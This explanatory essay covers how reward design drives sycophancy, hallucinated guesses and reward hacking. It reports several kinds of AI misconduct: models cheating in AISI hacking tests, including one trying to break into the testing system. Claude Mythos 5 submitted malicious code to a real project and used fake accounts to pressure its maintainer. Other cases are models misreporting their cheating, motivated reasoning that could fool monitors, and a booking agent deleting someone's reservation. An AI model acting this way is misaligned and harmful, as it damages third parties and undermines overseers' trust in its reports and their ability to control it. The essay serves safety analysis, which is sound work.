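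The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account measures how much each change contributed.

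Changes that seem harmless separately can cause trouble together. In a simplified example, a user plans to spend all their savings on a risky business. A frank reply scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change makes approval count for a quarter of the total, the frank reply still scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.68. If a second change raises approval's share to half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70.

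The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it largely measured the kind of approval the new reward encouraged. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when user trials look good.

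### Rewarding guesses

Models also state falsehoods that don't flatter the user. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Part of the problem begins in pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. For example, a date usually follows the words "Her birthday is", so a good predictor gives dates nearly all the probability. If nothing in its training data indicates her birthday, its best prediction spreads that probability across the whole year, and a date sampled from it will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

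The number of facts that appear only once in the training text gives a rough minimum for these errors, because it also estimates how many similar facts the text leaves out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and Vempala's result implies that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to other kinds of error by using a language model as a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They consider the classifier's error rate on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. If the model is well calibrated and the subject has far more possible errors than valid statements, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice that rate. A classifier that can't tell valid statements from errors at all is wrong half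 the time, so by this bound nearly everything the model writes on the subject is an error.

A model could avoid all such errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict ordinary text very badly. Falsehoods therefore come partly from training to predict text, not only from training for usefulness. Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages doing so.

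Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and declining to answer scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if the model is picking a birthday at random. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't change much while the main tests reward guessing.

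They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise respond "I don't know".

For example, suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses, and so on average gets 10 more right and 30 wrong.

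| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it admits ignorance | Score if it always guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The threshold works like the farmers' rule for covering crops. Someone settling a bet about a film might accept an answer that is 50% likely to be right, while a nurse checking a dose would want a much higher threshold. If the question states the threshold, a single model can be the best at every threshold. Otherwise, developers have to choose between a model that answers more questions and one that makes fewer mistakes.

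Developers can also reward calibration during post-training, so that rewarding correct answers doesn't have to make a model overconfident. Suppose the model must state its confidence q along with each answer, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus the Brier score of q. A model that has a probability p of being right, and reports it, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. It does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true confidence. A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns about 0.06 on average if the model reports 25% confidence, and −0.5 if it reports 100%.

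Kalai and colleagues' calculation shows what the usual grading rewards, but not how much that grading contributes to any particular model's guessing. If one model guessed far more often than another, the cause could be its data, size or post-training, or its developers could have set a lower threshold for answering. A low rate of guessing isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would never guess.

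### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing the intended task. For example, if developers reward a programming agent for passing tests, it may write code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. This code passes the tests but is useless to the person who wanted a working program.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, looked for similar behaviour in its tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computers, and rules limit the methods and targets it may use. In 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it examined sometimes tried to break the rules. Some searched the internet for the solution, and some attacked systems outside the exercise. When a setup error by AISI made one test impossible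 to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the testing system itself.

More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones, which suggests to AISI that training methods strongly influence the behaviour. When researchers questioned them afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI used another language model to find attempts to cheat, and it may have missed some.

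This evidence shows how finished models behave in tests, and is only indirect evidence about the rewards used to train them. Shortcuts may have earned rewards during training and become a habit, but AISI compared different finished models, not copies of one model trained with different rewards. A test that asks a model to break into computers may also make forbidden break-ins more likely than an ordinary office task would.

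A calculation shows why reward hacking could be hard to train away. Suppose a model earns 1 point for apparent success on a task, and the honest method works 30% of the time. Cheating works 90% of the time if it goes undetected, but loses 1 point if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a fraction d of attempts, cheating has an expected score of 0.9(1 − d) − d, or 0.9 − 1.9d. This is higher than the honest method's 0.3 unless the monitor catches at least about 32% of attempts. On a harder task, where the honest method works only 5% of the time, the monitor must catch about 45%. The penalty also favours cheating that the monitor can't detect, because such cheating still earns the point.

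### The AISI incident

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Without authorisation, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code.

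AISI's *Incident Report* found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI (2026) says the attack on the software project caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in a simulation with no internet connection. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue the task. Separately,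 they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and whether the rules allowed it.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. With all 16 and also a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The facts changed what the model said, but only the explicit instruction greatly changed what it did. Gemma 2 showed a milder form of this gap between words and actions when it calculated which button to press and then pressed another. In the AISI replay, a more accurate answer about who would be harmed didn't make the model safer.

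Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about the harm. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 most often gave invalid arguments for its claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. If human and AI maintainers are equally likely to have the file, seeing it should not change the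 model's estimate of the chance that the maintainer is human.

All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless mistakes would probably have supported both conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which the model reasons its way to the conclusion that its approach is acceptable. They warn that a monitor reading such reasoning might accept the excuse and miss the attack.

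Rewarding models for finishing tasks could produce this pattern, because reasoning that lets a model continue is more likely to end in a reward than reasoning that makes it stop. Bengio's group blames such failures on training that rewards models for the effects of their outputs. The replay can't confirm that explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they say testing this would require details of how Anthropic trained the model.

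Another weakness of the replay is that its maintainer really was simulated. A model that suspected this was right, and might have behaved differently with a real target. Järviniemi and colleagues still regard the attacks as important evidence of a fault, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse in the original incident, when the people were real. Some models also say they are in a simulation during ordinary use.

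### Benefits of the same kind of training

Post-training also makes models more truthful and more restrained in many situations. It made InstructGPT better than GPT-3 at following instructions and less likely to make things up. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces the misconceptions and conspiracy theories that a pretrained model picks up from its data. Refusals also depend on post-training, because a pure text predictor would write a swindler's letter on request if that were the likely continuation, but developers can reward a model for declining.

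Training on task results also teaches agents to persist. A programmer gains little from an agent that stops at the first failed test, and long projects require noticing mistakes and trying other methods. Persistence becomes dangerous when the only remaining methods are forbidden, as in AISI's impossible test. Developers want an agent that tries hard within the rules, so they have to reward it for stopping in such cases as well as for finishing tasks.

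Newer models did better in AISI's replay. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the experiment with the added information, though earlier Anthropic models often did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic suggests improved alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Opus 5.5 mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and models that mentioned this generally didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it suspected a simulation too often for its behaviour to be very informative.

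Anthropic has also reported that its models have improved substantially on older tests in which they resorted to blackmail. One likely reason is that it trained them on its constitution and on advice about ethical dilemmas, which improved their conduct well beyond the training examples. Its researchers still find other harmful behaviour in new simulated settings, so success on a known test doesn't show that a model will behave well in an unfamiliar one.

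### Which failures a better reward would fix

Some of these harms come from a badly chosen reward, and others from rewarding a model for its effects on the world. Guessing is the clearest example of the first kind. Developers can remove the reason to bluff by penalising wrong answers while still rewarding correct ones. This doesn't give the model a reason to influence events, because its answer to a question about someone's birthday can't change the date.

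Sycophancy is harder to fix. A company could ask users a month later whether the advice had worked, instead of counting thumbs-ups. That would penalise a model for praising a business plan that then failed. But the model could also raise its score by persuading users to attempt only easy things, or to expect less. As long as the reward depends on how people respond, a model can raise its score by changing the people instead of improving its advice.

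Agents can also raise their scores by changing things that their developers never thought to protect. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions media reports about an Australian who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent reportedly hacked the gym's system and removed someone else's booking. The reports don't establish how its developers trained it, but training that rewarded confirmed bookings would reinforce this behaviour.

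Developers could add a penalty for cancelling other people's reservations, but nobody can write a reward function that includes everything people care about. Such a function would in principle prevent all harms of this kind, so one could blame each of them on a badly chosen reward. Omissions from the reward matter more as an agent gains more ways to act. A model that only answers quiz questions can exploit mistakes in the grading, whereas an agent with internet access can exploit anything it can reach. Limiting access therefore helps even when the reward is wrong. After the July incident, AISI strengthened the security and monitoring of its tests so that they would prevent harm however a model behaved.
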